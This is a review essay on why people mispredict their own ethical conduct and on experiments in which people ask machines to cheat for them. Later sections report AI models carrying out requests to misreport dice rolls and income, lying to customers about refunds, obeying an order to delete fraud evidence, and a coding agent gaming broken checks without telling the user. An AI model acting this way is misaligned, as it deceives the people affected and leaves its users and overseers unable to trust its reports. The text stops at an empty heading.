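Psychologists have offered five main explanations for mistaken moral predictions. People may misjudge how they will feel, want different things when the moment comes, fail to notice that a decision is a moral one, rely too much on their current intentions, or remember their past conduct as better than it was. Several of these can affect the same person at once. The evidence for these explanations is uneven, partly because other laboratories could not replicate some well-known findings about dishonesty and some of the published data were fabricated.

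### Misjudging future feelings

A car seller who expects to lose sleep over hiding a broken gearbox from a buyer will probably predict that they would tell the truth. If the shame would actually be mild and brief, it will do less to prevent the lie than the seller expects.

People overestimate how strongly, and for how long, an event will affect their feelings, an error Wilson and Gilbert call the impact bias. In one study they review, students predicted how happy they would be a year after their university assigned them to an attractive or unattractive dormitory. They expected the building to make a large difference, but it made almost none.

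One cause is that people overlook their own ability to cope. After something bad happens, they find explanations that make it hurt less, usually without noticing, so they leave this out of their forecasts. A seller who hid a car's fault may later decide that any sensible buyer would have paid a mechanic to inspect it. People who expect to feel ashamed but don't foresee such excuses will overestimate how well shame will keep them honest.

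Researchers disagree about how large the impact bias is. In 2012 the psychologist Linda Levine and three colleagues argued that question wording produced part of the bias, because researchers often asked people to predict how they would feel about an event and later asked them how they felt in general. Wilson and Gilbert replied that the bias also appeared in studies without this flaw.

People who are calm also misjudge how they will act when emotions or cravings are strong. *Harnessing Our Inner Angels and Demons* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2008) describes the economist George Loewenstein's view that these feelings often overwhelm people at the moment of decision. A person can sincerely plan to lose weight and then, when hungry, order a cheeseburger with extra fries.

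People who overestimate their future guilt will probably behave worse than they predict, while those who underestimate their nerves may behave better than they predict, as the calm forecasters in Toronto did. The women who imagined the harassing job interview overestimated their anger and underestimated their fear.

People could misjudge so many feelings that researchers can find one to fit almost any result. A proper test has to specify in advance which feeling people will misjudge and what it would make them do. The false-feedback experiments by Teper and colleagues came close, but they tested arousal, not guilt.

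### The want self and the should self

*The Ethical Mirage* (2010), by Ann Tenbrunsel, Kristina Diekmann, Kimberly Wade-Benzoni and Max Bazerman, attributes wrong forecasts to a change in people's motives over time. Its model uses two selves as a metaphor for these motives. The want self seeks what is attractive now, and the should self seeks what the person thinks they ought to do. The should self dominates when people predict their conduct, the want self when they act, and the should self again when they look back. Rees and colleagues argue that during a negotiation, people think less about their principles and more about what is practical for them at that moment.

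Distance in time may cause the change. Milkman and colleagues review research suggesting that people think about distant events abstractly and near ones concretely. A seller might see the gearbox as a question of honesty a month before the sale, but think about the $800 and whether the car will be gone before the insurance is due once a buyer is in the driveway.

Milkman and colleagues also give a formal definition, which compares two options. The want option gives more utility, or satisfaction, straight away, and the should option gives more in total over all later periods. Let w₀ and s₀ be the immediate utilities of the want and should options, let w₁, w₂ and s₁, s₂ and so on be the later ones, and let δ be a number just below 1 that slightly discounts each period of delay. Both of these conditions must hold:

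w₀ > s₀

δw₁ + δ²w₂ + … < δs₁ + δ²s₂ + …

The should option is not always better overall, because a large enough immediate benefit can outweigh the later cost.

To explain why people switch between the two, Milkman and colleagues combine the definition with a model by the economist David Laibson, in which people multiply all future utility by a further factor, β, which is well below 1. Suppose that lying about the gearbox gives the seller 6 units of satisfaction on the day of the sale and then 8 units of worry and regret, while telling the truth gives 0 at both times. If β is 0.5 and δ is close enough to 1 to ignore, the seller values the options as follows.

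| | A month before the sale | With the buyer in the driveway |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | 0.5 × (6 − 8) = −1 | 6 − 0.5 × 8 = 2 |
| Tell the truth | 0 | 0 |

A month ahead, the gain and the regret are both in the future, so β shrinks both and the seller prefers the truth. On the day, β shrinks only the regret, so with these utilities the seller prefers the lie if β is below 0.75. If the lie were worth 10 units on the day instead of 6, the seller would prefer lying at both times.

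To explain wrong forecasts, the model must also assume that people do not foresee their change of preference, because a seller who knew their own β could do the sums in the table and predict the lie.

Some evidence from outside ethics supports both parts. *Want-Should Conflict*, by Bitterly, Mislavsky and colleagues, describes an experiment in which the average participant chose $50 now over $100 in six months, but $100 in 18 months over $50 in 12 months. It also describes gym members who paid for unlimited use when paying per visit would have cost less, which suggests they expected to exercise more than they did.

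Other support for the want/should model has weakened. Bitterly and colleagues partly explain want choices by ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use, but a 2016 replication in 23 laboratories found almost no such effect. The model doesn't need ego depletion, because Laibson's discounting produces the reversal on its own.

A more serious difficulty is that the formal definition depends on when benefits arrive, not on whether an act is right. Someone may find it unpleasant to lie on a job application but then enjoy a higher salary for years, which makes the lie the "should" option under the definition. The model predicts overly flattering forecasts only when wrongdoing benefits the wrongdoer immediately and harms them later. The Toronto arithmetic test seems to fit that description, because cheating immediately spared students a tedious sum, yet the forecasts were too harsh.

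### Ethical fading

In the want/should model, people can feel torn and give in to what they want. Ethical fading happens when they no longer notice a conflict. Tenbrunsel and Messick trace ethical fading to self-deception, which lets people act in their own interest while believing they have kept to their principles.

Tenbrunsel and Messick list euphemism as one of four things that help people deceive themselves. A seller who would hesitate to tell an AI to "hide the gearbox fault" may happily tell it to "keep the description positive".

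Moral predictions also go wrong because people slip gradually. The seller first leaves the gearbox out of the advertisement, then writes that the car "runs well", then tells a buyer who asks that there are no known problems. Each step looks small beside the one before. Codreanu (2026), in *Ethical Fading as Systemic Vulnerability*, argues that ethical failures in complex organisations more often build up this way than through a single deliberate act, but the paper is a theoretical review and does not test the claim.

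Gino and Bazerman (2009) tested slippage in four laboratory studies. Participants had to catch other people cheating, and they criticised cheating less when it grew gradually than when it increased suddenly. These studies concern tolerance of other people's conduct, which may differ from tolerance of one's own. There is also reason to be cautious about Gino's work, as explained below.

People also tend to believe that they caused an act when it has pleasant associations and that someone else caused it when it has unpleasant ones (Moore, 2016, *Always the hero to ourselves*). Intermediaries make this easier. Rees and colleagues cite experiments in which observers were less outraged when an organisation had a third party do its dirty work than when it acted directly. They suggest that people who hire agents may themselves lose sight of the ethics when nobody objects.

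The last of the four reasons is that people have a limited view of themselves and their situation. The seller knows all about their own need for $8,000 but very little about the buyer who will be stuck at the roadside in January. Rees and colleagues think large rewards and competition narrow people's attention in this way.

The best-known evidence for fading comes from *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 1999), which studied dilemmas in which people could choose whether to cooperate. Some versions added surveillance and a weak penalty for not cooperating, and people cooperated less in these than when there was no penalty. The second of the paper's three studies suggested that this happened because the penalty led people to see the choice as a business decision rather than an ethical one. Someone who would have cooperated because it was right may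 instead consider whether the fine is worth paying, and decide that it is.

More recent experiments in *It's Just Business* (Rees, Tenbrunsel and Diekmann, 2022) had similar results. Framing a decision as a business or an ethical one changed how much people misrepresented the facts. People also differed between the two frames in how much they weighed costs against benefits, how concerned they were for others and how abstractly they thought. Manipulating these ways of thinking could strengthen or weaken the frame's effect on deception.

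The way people see a decision affects how honestly they act, but it is less certain that they fail to notice the moral issue. A negotiator who thinks of a sale as business may know that a statement is false and consider it acceptable in a negotiation. In a 1998 experiment by Tenbrunsel, negotiators with a chance of winning $100 misrepresented their information more than those with a chance of winning $1. The larger prize may have kept them from noticing the moral issue, which is called ethical fading, or they may have noticed it and wanted the money more.

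Rees and colleagues cite a result that is harder to explain as calculation. In a 2009 experiment by Mary Kern and Dolly Chugh, negotiators who faced a possible loss were more likely to lie than those who faced a possible gain, but only under time pressure. If people had lied after careful thought, more time should not have removed the difference. But acting automatically is not quite the same as being unaware of the ethics, and Rees and colleagues accept that researchers still have to confirm the role of fading in the negotiation findings they review.

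If fading causes bad forecasts, the error should be largest when the forecasting question draws attention to a moral issue that the real situation hides. The Palermo experiment fits this explanation poorly, because most of the students who were alone with the experimenter wrote the misleading message even though he hardly hid the moral issue.

### Giving too much weight to present intentions

People also overestimate how likely they are to do things that involve no temptation, such as painting a living room. Poon, Koehler and Buehler (2014), in *On the psychology of self-prediction*, questioned shoppers leaving a hardware store with supplies for a home or gardening project. The 130 shoppers they later reached had given themselves, on average, a 92% chance of finishing within 30 days, but 75% reported finishing. In a telephone survey, 266 adults in Ontario chose something they hoped to do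 within three months but had not started. They gave themselves, on average, a 67% chance of doing it, but 31% did.

Poon and colleagues found little sign that people predict wrongly because they forget about obstacles, such as running out of paint or having to do their taxes. They asked some people to rate the likely obstacles before making a prediction and others to do so afterwards. In the telephone survey, both groups overestimated their chances by 36 percentage points. People did not play down the obstacles either. They rated the effect of the obstacles at 5.8 out of 10 in advance and 6.0 when the researchers called back three months later.

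When people predicted their own behavior, they relied too heavily on how strongly they intended to act. Strong intentions made them more likely to follow through, but by less than they assumed. In the telephone survey, each extra point on a ten-point scale of intention added about 3.5 percentage points to the overestimate. The pattern among the shoppers was similar but not statistically significant, perhaps because nearly 80% of them had rated their intention at the top of the scale.

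The habit persisted in a third study, with 266 students who were eligible to give blood. Some students rated a list of things that might prevent them from donating, including forgetting, being busy and finding the location inconvenient. These students agreed more than the others that such things could affect them, but their predictions did not change.

Poon and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Koehler and Poon that invited people to take part in an online survey for a student's research. Telling people that the student could not finish without them strengthened their intentions and raised their predicted likelihood of taking part, but had little effect on how many did. A reminder just before the survey had little effect on predictions but clearly increased participation.

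These results are limited because Poon and colleagues measured only obstacles that people could think of when asked, and many others go unforeseen. They cite work by Emily Balcetis and David Dunning in which people failed to anticipate how onlookers or a bad mood would affect their willingness to help someone. Social pressure, such as the presence of onlookers, matters more to ethics than practical obstacles like a shortage of paint.

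None of the studies by Poon and colleagues concerns honesty, so we can only infer that their findings apply to moral forecasts. If they do, a seller who feels completely determined to mention the gearbox will say there is a 99% chance of doing so, when perhaps 80% would be realistic. People could also overestimate how unethically they will act. Someone who sees no harm in looking up an answer on a tedious test may intend to do it and predict many more key presses than they would make.

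Experience does not seem to help much. In the telephone survey, people aged 40 and over overestimated their chances by 38 points and younger people by 33. A possible reason is that people feel more similar to their future selves than to their past selves, as NHH's *Does Self-Projection Have a Dominant Temporal Direction?* (2026) reports in its summary of 12 studies with more than 11,000 people in nine countries. They may therefore treat a present resolution as a good guide to their future behaviour and dismiss old lapses as if someone else had committed them. This, too, is an inference, because the finding is about felt similarity, not the accuracy of predictions.

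### Flattering memory

*The Ethical Mirage* argues that people often fail to notice that they keep making the same wrong predictions, because the should self also shapes what they remember. Ethical Systems' *Decision Making* says that people predict they will behave well and later remember that they did, so they never see their own record. Tenbrunsel tells Notre Dame News that this helps explain why most people wrongly believe they are more ethical than the majority of their peers.

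Flattering memory cannot produce the first mistaken forecast. It would only explain why later forecasts do not improve.

Maryam Kouchaki and Francesca Gino reported in 2016 that people's memories of their own unethical acts become less clear and vivid over time, an effect they called unethical amnesia. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Memories of Unethical Actions Fade Faster*, people who had poorer memories of a die-throwing task in which they could cheat were more likely to cheat again, and the researchers concluded that forgetting leads to repeated dishonesty.

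This finding has not held up. FORRT's *Memories of unethical actions become obfuscated over time*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists two attempts to repeat the work, by Stanley and colleagues in 2018 and Holzmeister and colleagues in 2024, and records both as failures. The 2018 attempt used imagined actions, so it did not test memories of real cheating, but the evidence for unethical amnesia is now too weak to base an argument on.

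Other research supports a different kind of flattering memory, in which people remember the event but recall their part in it as better than it was. *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions* (2020) reports that people tended to recall being more generous than they were, mainly when they had fallen short of their own standards of fairness. In *That's Not How I Remember It*, consumers remembered a product's ethical qualities better when those qualities were good than when they were bad, though this finding is about memory of a product rather than of one's own conduct.

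An accurate memory may not correct a forecast either. People can remember lying, blame the pressure they were under, and still predict that they will be honest next time. But people can sometimes learn. Bitterly and colleagues describe customers of an online DVD rental service who put off watching the films they thought they should watch. More experienced customers did this less.

### Failed replications and fabricated data

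Kouchaki and Gino's study is one of several prominent studies of dishonesty whose findings have been called into question. Another, by Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely (2008), seemed to show that a moral reminder could stop people cheating.

The 229 participants searched grids of numbers for pairs that added up to ten, and two of them, chosen at random, would receive $10 for every grid they said they had solved. Some could cheat because they kept the page and reported their own scores. Before the task, each person wrote down either the Ten Commandments they could remember or ten books they had read at school. Among those who could cheat, people who recalled books claimed to have solved 4.22 grids on average, compared with 2.77 for those who recalled the Commandments. People who could not cheat solved about three, whatever they had recalled.

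*Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* (Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories with 5,786 participants. The main analysis covered the 4,674 people in the 19 laboratories that met the inclusion criteria. People who recalled the Commandments claimed 0.11 more solved grids than those who recalled books, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more. In the original study, they claimed 1.45 fewer. Including all 25 laboratories did not reproduce the original effect either, and the results did not differ noticeably between more and less religious groups.

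This result counts against a simple version of ethical fading. If people cheat because they have stopped thinking about morality, reminding them of it should reduce cheating. But the replication is an imperfect test of that idea. On the main measure, participants who recalled books claimed only 0.15 more grids when they could cheat than when they could not, so there was little cheating to prevent. The Commandments are also a reminder of morality in general, which people may not connect with filling in a score sheet.

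A second setback came in 2021, when Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson, who run the blog Data Colada, published evidence that someone had fabricated data in *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* (2012), by Lisa Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman. The data came from an experiment in which drivers supposedly reported their mileage more honestly when they signed a declaration at the top of an insurance form instead of the bottom. The journal retracted the paper that year. Ariely, who had obtained the data from an insurer, denied fabricating them.

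In 2023 the same three researchers reported signs of tampering in four papers that Gino co-authored, including in another experiment from the 2012 paper. Harvard concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct and revoked her tenure in 2025. Gino denies falsifying data.

Neither the unethical amnesia paper nor the one on gradual slippage is among those four. Many Co-Authors, a website Gino's co-authors set up to disclose who collected the data in their joint work, has a page for the amnesia paper, *Memories Of Unethical Actions Become Obfuscated Over Time*. A listing there is not evidence of misconduct. The amnesia result is unreliable because it failed to replicate, and the slippage result needs an independent replication.

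The main papers on the want/should model and ethical fading do not depend on the fabricated data. Bazerman co-authored several of them and the retracted 2012 paper, but Data Colada did not accuse him of fabrication. Even so, the retraction and the failed replication removed two of the best-known reasons to believe that a brief moral prompt makes people honest.

### Which explanations survive?

| Explanation | Expected error | State of the evidence |
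|---|---|---|
| Misjudged feelings | Either direction, depending on the feeling | Good for emotions in general; some experiments on moral forecasts |
| Want and should selves | Too flattering when wrongdoing pays at once | Good for money and exercise; a poor fit with the arithmetic test |
| Ethical fading | Too flattering when the situation hides the moral issue | Good for the effect of framing; weak for lack of awareness |
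| Weight on present intentions | Towards whatever the person now intends | Good for chores and similar plans; untested for honesty |
| Flattering memory | None at first, but old errors persist | Mixed; unethical amnesia failed to replicate |

People's predictions about others help distinguish between these explanations. In the Cornell daffodil study, students were nearly right about their peers but far too optimistic about themselves. This fits well with the idea that people predict their own behavior from their intentions. A student can feel their own wish to help the American Cancer Society but not anyone else's, so they have to base their predictions about others on what students usually do. If students had misjudged how strongly guilt or money affects people, both predictions should have been distorted.

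The Dutch students who read about the misleading message were badly wrong about their peers as well as themselves. Their good intentions can't explain the error about their peers. They seem to have misjudged what it is like to have an experimenter standing there asking, which fits the research on how calm people misjudge heated states better than the research on flattering self-images.

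## Do people ask an AI to cheat when they would not cheat themselves?

Köbis and colleagues found that people were much more likely to choose dishonesty when they delegated a task to a machine than when they did it themselves. One in twenty people who did the task themselves was dishonest. Among those who delegated it, about one in four asked for dishonesty when they had to write explicit rules, and about six in seven did when they set the machine's goal with a dial.

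The project took 13 experiments and more than 8,000 participants, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

### Reporting dice through a machine

Participants watched a die roll ten times on a screen and reported each result. They earned from one cent for reporting a 1 to six cents for reporting a 6. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents, while someone who reported ten sixes earned the maximum of 60.

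Those stakes are tiny, but other researchers have found that cheating in this task is correlated with fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive selling. Showing the rolls on a screen probably made people more honest, since they had less privacy than someone rolling a real die. With full privacy, fewer people might have been honest when reporting the rolls themselves, and the gap between them and people who delegated might have been smaller.

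In the first experiment, Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned 597 people in the United States to four groups. One group reported their own rolls, and the other three had to let a simple program report for them.

People who gave the program explicit rules entered the number it should report for each face of the die. People who used example data chose one of three sets of past reports to train it on. In one set the reports were always true, in another they were sometimes too high, and in the third they were always six. Each set showed ten rolls but only five reports, to mimic how programmers rarely read all of their training data.

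The goal dial had seven settings, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The program raised the reported rolls until they reached a total between 35 and 60, depending on how close the dial was to "maximize profit". Only the "maximize accuracy" setting counted as honest, and the five in the middle counted as partial cheating.

The second experiment, with 801 people, was the same except that those offered a machine could choose to report the rolls themselves instead. Among people who delegated, the results were almost identical to the first experiment's.

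| How people reported | Honest | Delegation gap |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 95% | – |
| Explicit rules | 75% | 20 points |
| Example data | 50% | 45 points |
| Goal dial | 15% | 80 points |

Sampling error can't explain much of the largest gap. In the first experiment, the 95% confidence interval for honesty was 90% to 98% when people acted for themselves and 8% to 19% when they used the dial. The results also can't come only from dishonest people choosing to use a machine, because participants in the first experiment could not choose whether to use one.

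The researchers had not expected the 20-point gap for explicit rules. They thought that telling a program to report a 6 whenever the die shows a 1 would feel much like lying in person, because the person has to spell out the lie. But people who write rules make all their decisions before they see a roll, while people who report in person are tempted after each of ten rolls. Some of the gap may come from deciding in advance rather than from using a machine.

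### Instructions in plain language

Most people now instruct AI agents in writing. In a third study, 390 people reported their own rolls, wrote instructions for a human agent and wrote instructions for a chatbot, in random order. Afterwards they said what they had meant each agent to report for each roll.

By that measure, 25% of the instructions asked for dishonesty, about the same share as with explicit rules. In the first experiment, 5% of participants were dishonest in person, so the delegation gap would be 20 points. The comparison is rough because participants in the third study first watched short videos of honest and dishonest reporting, which may have made some of them think of cheating.

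Outside readers classed 40% of the instructions as dishonest, more than the writers did. The difference came mainly from requests for partial cheating, which the readers saw in 25% of the instructions and the writers admitted to in 10%. OpenAI's GPT-4 classed 26% of the same instructions as dishonest, close to the writers' own account.

People asked for no more cheating from the chatbot than from the human agent. This suggests that the delegation gap for written instructions comes from handing the task to someone else, human or machine. AI matters more because it offers interfaces that a human assistant does not, such as choosing a data set to train it on or setting a dial.

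A fourth study replaced the dice with a tax return. People earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income, knowing that 35% of what they declared would go to the Red Cross. They again wrote instructions for both kinds of agent. On average, they wanted the machine to declare 82.9% of their income and the human 85.0%.

That difference was statistically significant but small. For each dollar earned, people hid about two cents more when instructing the machine, which cost the Red Cross about 0.7 cents. Köbis and colleagues point out that a tax authority would still notice a loss of this size across a whole population. Without knowing which agent the instructions were for, readers who compared them saw no difference.

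Honest requests were again the most common. Of the 1,390 instructions given by 695 people, 1,083 (78%) asked the agent to declare everything. The researchers had excluded another 257 people, more than a quarter of the original 993 participants, because their instructions made no sense. Most of them had misunderstood the fairly simple task and told the agent to work out the tax or change its rate, so they were not necessarily trying to cheat.

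After both studies, 74% of participants said they would rather do such a task themselves in future. The preference was strongest among honest participants, but most of those who had cheated also felt this way. Participants were stating a preference, not predicting what they would do. Typing ten numbers is also less work than explaining to someone else how to type them, so people might answer differently about a longer task, such as handling three weeks of messages from car buyers.

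People can also delegate by choosing an agent based on its record. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues let people pick an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier rolls. Participants preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest agent if it was a machine.

### Do the agents obey?

A dishonest instruction does no harm if the agent refuses it. The researchers gave the written instructions to GPT-4 and to human agents, who could earn a bonus by doing what the writer wanted. In the dice task, human agents carried out 42% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, and GPT-4 carried out 93%. In the tax task, the figures were 26% and 61%.

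The human agents were less honest in the tax task than those percentages suggest. When instructed to declare none of the income, humans and machines each declared all of it in 35% of cases. The main difference was that humans more often declared part of it, in 39% of cases compared with 4% for the machines.

More obedient agents lead to more cheating even if people's requests stay the same. In the dice task, 55 of the 390 people (14%) asked the chatbot to cheat as much as possible. At that rate, about six in every 100 people would ask for this and get it if they used human agents, compared with about 13 if they used GPT-4.

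Three other models also complied with most requests for full cheating at dice. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of them, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. Köbis and colleagues then tried to stop all four models with guardrails, which were extra messages against dishonesty. One was a general reminder about fairness and integrity, one pointed out that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and one prohibited misreporting. They put each message either in the system prompt, which holds an operator's standing instructions and is hidden from users, or at the end of the user's message.

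GPT-4 became mostly honest with any of the six combinations. The three newer models kept cheating in most cases unless the flat prohibition came at the end of the user's message. Guardrails at the end of the user's message also worked best in the tax task, where even the milder ones made every model except Llama mostly honest. Relying on the user's message is a problem, because someone who wants the model to lie is unlikely to add a sentence forbidding it. A company could add one automatically, but it would have to foresee each kind of cheating.

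### Newer models differ widely

Those models date from 2023 and 2024, so how often they followed dishonest orders is now mainly of historical interest. In tests from 2026, some models almost always refused such orders, while many others almost always followed them.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents. In one example, a customer has a right to a refund on their card, but the company would prefer to keep the money. A false denial counted as a lie only if the model had already correctly answered a neutral question about the customer's rights. When the prompt ordered them to deny the claim and invent a reason, 13 of the 18 models lied in more than 80% of cases, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never did.

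The same test included a condition closer to the goal dial, in which the prompt gave the agent a business incentive but did not mention lying. On average, agents lied in about 25% of cases, compared with about 69% when they were ordered to lie. DeepSeek-V4-Pro still lied in just over half of cases, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lied in 9% to 16%, down from about 87% when ordered to. A principal who asks only for a good result may therefore get an honest or a dishonest agent, depending on the model. The order to lie also came with worked examples of how to do it, which may explain part of the difference.

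Whether a model obeys also depends on how serious the request is. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) gave 16 models a fictional scenario in which a chief executive orders an AI agent to delete messages showing fraud and an attack on an employee. Twelve models obeyed in at least half of their ten runs. The other four never obeyed, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had carried out 98% of requests to cheat at dice. It may have complied with the dice requests because only a few cents were at stake.

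The wording of a prohibition still affects whether models obey it. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models choose a supplier when the law favoured environmentally certified ones, which cost nearly twice as much. When the rule was worded as a command, ten of the models chose a certified supplier every time. When the prompt only mentioned that a regulation existed, compliance ranged from 19% to 100%. Adding a small fine that was unlikely to be imposed to the command cut Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 100% to 34%, much as weak penalties made people less cooperative in Tenbrunsel and Messick's dilemmas.

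An agent can also cheat when nobody asks it to. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports a test with programming tasks that the agents could not complete honestly, because one of the checks was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 120 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103, usually without clearly telling the user about the problem. Yet it had never endorsed a shortcut when asked about 200 hypothetical dilemmas. So even a seller who correctly predicts that they will give honest instructions may be wrong about what happens to the buyer.

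### Why would vague instructions lead to more cheating?

Köbis and colleagues attribute their results to people's reluctance to lie. People like to see themselves as honest and want others to see them that way, so many will give up 25 cents to avoid a lie. Giving the machine explicit rules leaves them almost as reluctant, because they still have to state the lie. They are less reluctant when they use a goal dial, because they state only a goal and the machine works out how to reach it.

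Some commercial products work in a similar way. The researchers mention Rytr, a writing tool that turned users' vague guidance into product reviews with specific false claims, so users did not have to make up the details themselves. The US Federal Trade Commission approved a final order against Rytr's maker in 2024.

People used other people to do wrong on their behalf long before they had AI. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), people either decided for themselves how much money to share with a stranger or hired an agent to decide. Strangers received significantly less when people used agents, and often close to nothing.

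Delegating can also protect people from blame. In the experiments in *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012), people could divide money fairly or unfairly, or let someone else decide, and the recipients could then punish them. Delegating shifted much of the responsibility to the delegate, and people's wish to avoid punishment was a strong reason they delegated.

People may find it harder to shift blame onto an AI than onto another person. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) let participants pay to punish others who had acted selfishly after receiving advice. Participants were somewhat more lenient if the advice had been selfish, but no more lenient when it came from an AI than when it came from a human. They also held people more responsible for following an AI's advice than a human's. The people being judged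 had acted themselves after taking advice, so someone who delegated the whole act might be judged differently.

### Fading, deniability or a different reading?

Economists often describe the cost of breaking a norm with a formula, and it helps to separate the possible reasons for the cheating. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, give a version for games of cooperation. If someone cooperates less than the norm requires, their utility is:

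u = x − γ(c − c\*)²

Here x is the money they receive, c is how much they cooperate, c\* is how much the norm requires, and γ is how strongly they want to follow it. If c stands for honesty instead, a goal dial could increase cheating in three ways. People may stop thinking about the norm, as in ethical fading, which lowers γ. They may tell themselves that an ambiguous setting is not really a lie, so that c seems closer to c\*. Or they may think a looser standard applies when they use the dial, which lowers c\*.

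The looser standard is plausible because the dial presents accuracy and profit as two legitimate aims. A participant could see the middle setting as a sensible balance, or assume that researchers who offer a "maximize profit" setting don't mind if people use it. Participants who report their own rolls get no such hint that pursuing profit is acceptable.

Köbis and colleagues tested several other explanations for this result. The result stayed the same when they relabelled the ends of the dial "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit", so it does not depend on how people understood the word "accuracy". It also held when they compared the average reported roll instead of counting honest people, so it does not come from classing every middle setting as cheating. A separate group mostly understood what a program would do after training on each data set.

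Some people may have clicked carelessly, but many must have chosen the profit end of the dial deliberately. If everyone had chosen among the seven settings at random, about 14% would have landed on each. That is close to the 15% who chose the honest setting, but at least 28% chose the profit end. The 28% is based on the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's statement that between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial cheated fully.

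These checks don't rule out the possibility that people took the dial as permission to cheat, since the new labels still presented profit as a goal. A better test would state next to the dial that every setting except one will make the program report false numbers. People who still chose profit after reading that would be very unlikely to have misunderstood the task.

In the second experiment, about half of the participants delegated, whichever interface they had. The researchers had expected more of them to delegate when the interface was vague, as would happen if people deliberately looked for a way to cheat without admitting it. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review, interprets the experiments as showing that people prefer their agents to be covertly dishonest. This interpretation goes further than the evidence, because participants used vagueness when they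 had it but did not seek it out.

People can be as vague as they like in plain language, yet about three-quarters of the instructions asked for honesty. The dial gives people a vague request to choose, but in a text box they have to think of one themselves. The outside readers' suspicions suggest that some people did write evasively, though GPT-4's assessments did not match those suspicions.

Ethical fading has the least direct evidence. It can't easily explain why some people wrote explicit rules telling the program to lie, so it more plausibly explains the 60-point gap between the rules and the dial than the first 20-point gap. The researchers asked participants how guilty and responsible they felt, but found no clear pattern. Even a clear pattern would have been hard to interpret, because someone may feel no guilt after failing to notice a moral question or after deciding that 25 cents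 didn't matter.

The results fit best with a mild form of deniability, in which people accept an excuse if the interface provides one but don't look for one. The results don't show how much of the cheating came from people who thought the dial meant cheating was allowed.

### Do people hold machines to a lower standard?

People might ask an AI to cheat because they think the rules of decent behaviour apply less strictly to AI. Niszczota and Antoniou tested a related idea with 1,153 people in the United Kingdom. Participants rated how socially appropriate it was to give a stranger each possible share of £10, from nothing to all of it. Half rated the choices of a person, and half rated those of a language model acting for a person. The researchers paid a bonus for matching the most common answer, to encourage participants to report the general norm rather than only their own opinion.

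Both groups rated an equal split as the most appropriate choice. But participants judged the language model more harshly for eight of the 11 possible splits, including the equal one. The largest difference was for giving away £4, where the model's average rating was 0.21 lower on a scale from −1 to 1. The gap was larger for selfish splits than for generous ones.

In a second experiment, 1,505 people in the United States judged whether it was appropriate to reject an offer, which left both sides with nothing. They considered it no less appropriate for a language model to reject an offer on someone's behalf than for a person to reject it. They seem to accept machines enforcing fairness but to dislike machines dividing the money.

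These results are evidence against the idea that people excuse machines, but they concern fairness, and the participants were judging other people's agents. A car seller may be outraged when a buyer's agent lies about having a cheaper offer elsewhere, yet not mind when their own agent leaves out information.

### Has anyone asked people to predict their instructions?

No published study appears to have asked people what they would tell an AI to do when they could gain from dishonesty, then compared their answers with real instructions. The closest evidence is about whether people delegate at all. In economic games described in *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), participants expected others to hand decisions to an AI, rating this 2.86 on a scale from 0 to 4. The researchers judged that participants had predicted the actual behaviour well. People delegated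 38% of decisions when others could see that they had delegated and 42% when others could not.

Those beliefs were about other people's use of AI, not what they would ask it to do. Someone can know that they will use an agent to sell their car without knowing whether they will let it lie.

Without a direct test, we can only calculate the error in people's predictions under different assumptions. Suppose people expect to be as honest with a goal dial as they are when they report dice in person. Then 95% would predict that they would choose an honest setting, but 15% would do so, making the forecast 80 percentage points too high. If they instead relied on their experience with explicit rules and predicted 75% honesty for every interface, they would be right about rules, but their forecast would be 25 points too high for example data and 60 points too high for the dial.

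| Forecast of honest instructions | Error with rules | Error with example data | Error with a goal dial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, as in person | 20 points too high | 45 points too high | 80 points too high |
| 75%, as with rules | None | 25 points too high | 60 points too high |
| 15%, as with a dial | 60 points too low | 35 points too low | None |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. People overestimated their willingness to refuse an experimenter's request. On the arithmetic test, however, they expected to look up far more answers than test-takers did, and their predictions for the mind game were about right. The mind game resembles the dice task most closely, since both involve a false report for a small sum. If people predicted their behaviour in the dice task as accurately, many might foresee that they would turn the dial towards profit.

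People may also find it easier to predict how they would set a dial than whether they would stand up to someone. Someone imagining a hostile job interview has to guess how frightened they will be, but someone imagining a dial can picture almost everything the real user sees, except that no real money is at stake. This is a reason to expect people to predict their instructions to an AI more accurately than their conduct in person, even if they cheat far more when they delegate. It doesn't apply to people who make the prediction before knowing which interface they will use.

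Researchers could easily test this directly by randomly assigning some people to set the dial for real money and others to look at the same dial and say where they would set it. Repeating the test with rules and with example data would show whether people realise how much the interface affects them.

The delegation results also need independent confirmation. The second experiment reproduced the first, but the same team ran both, and no other team appears to have published a direct replication by late 2026. Some later work is theoretical, such as *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), which models how AI systems that behave morally could change which kinds of people prosper in a population. The model assumes that each person's preferences stay fixed during an interaction, so it can't be used to test whether a dial makes someone less honest than they expected to be.

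## Does deciding in advance make people's instructions fairer?

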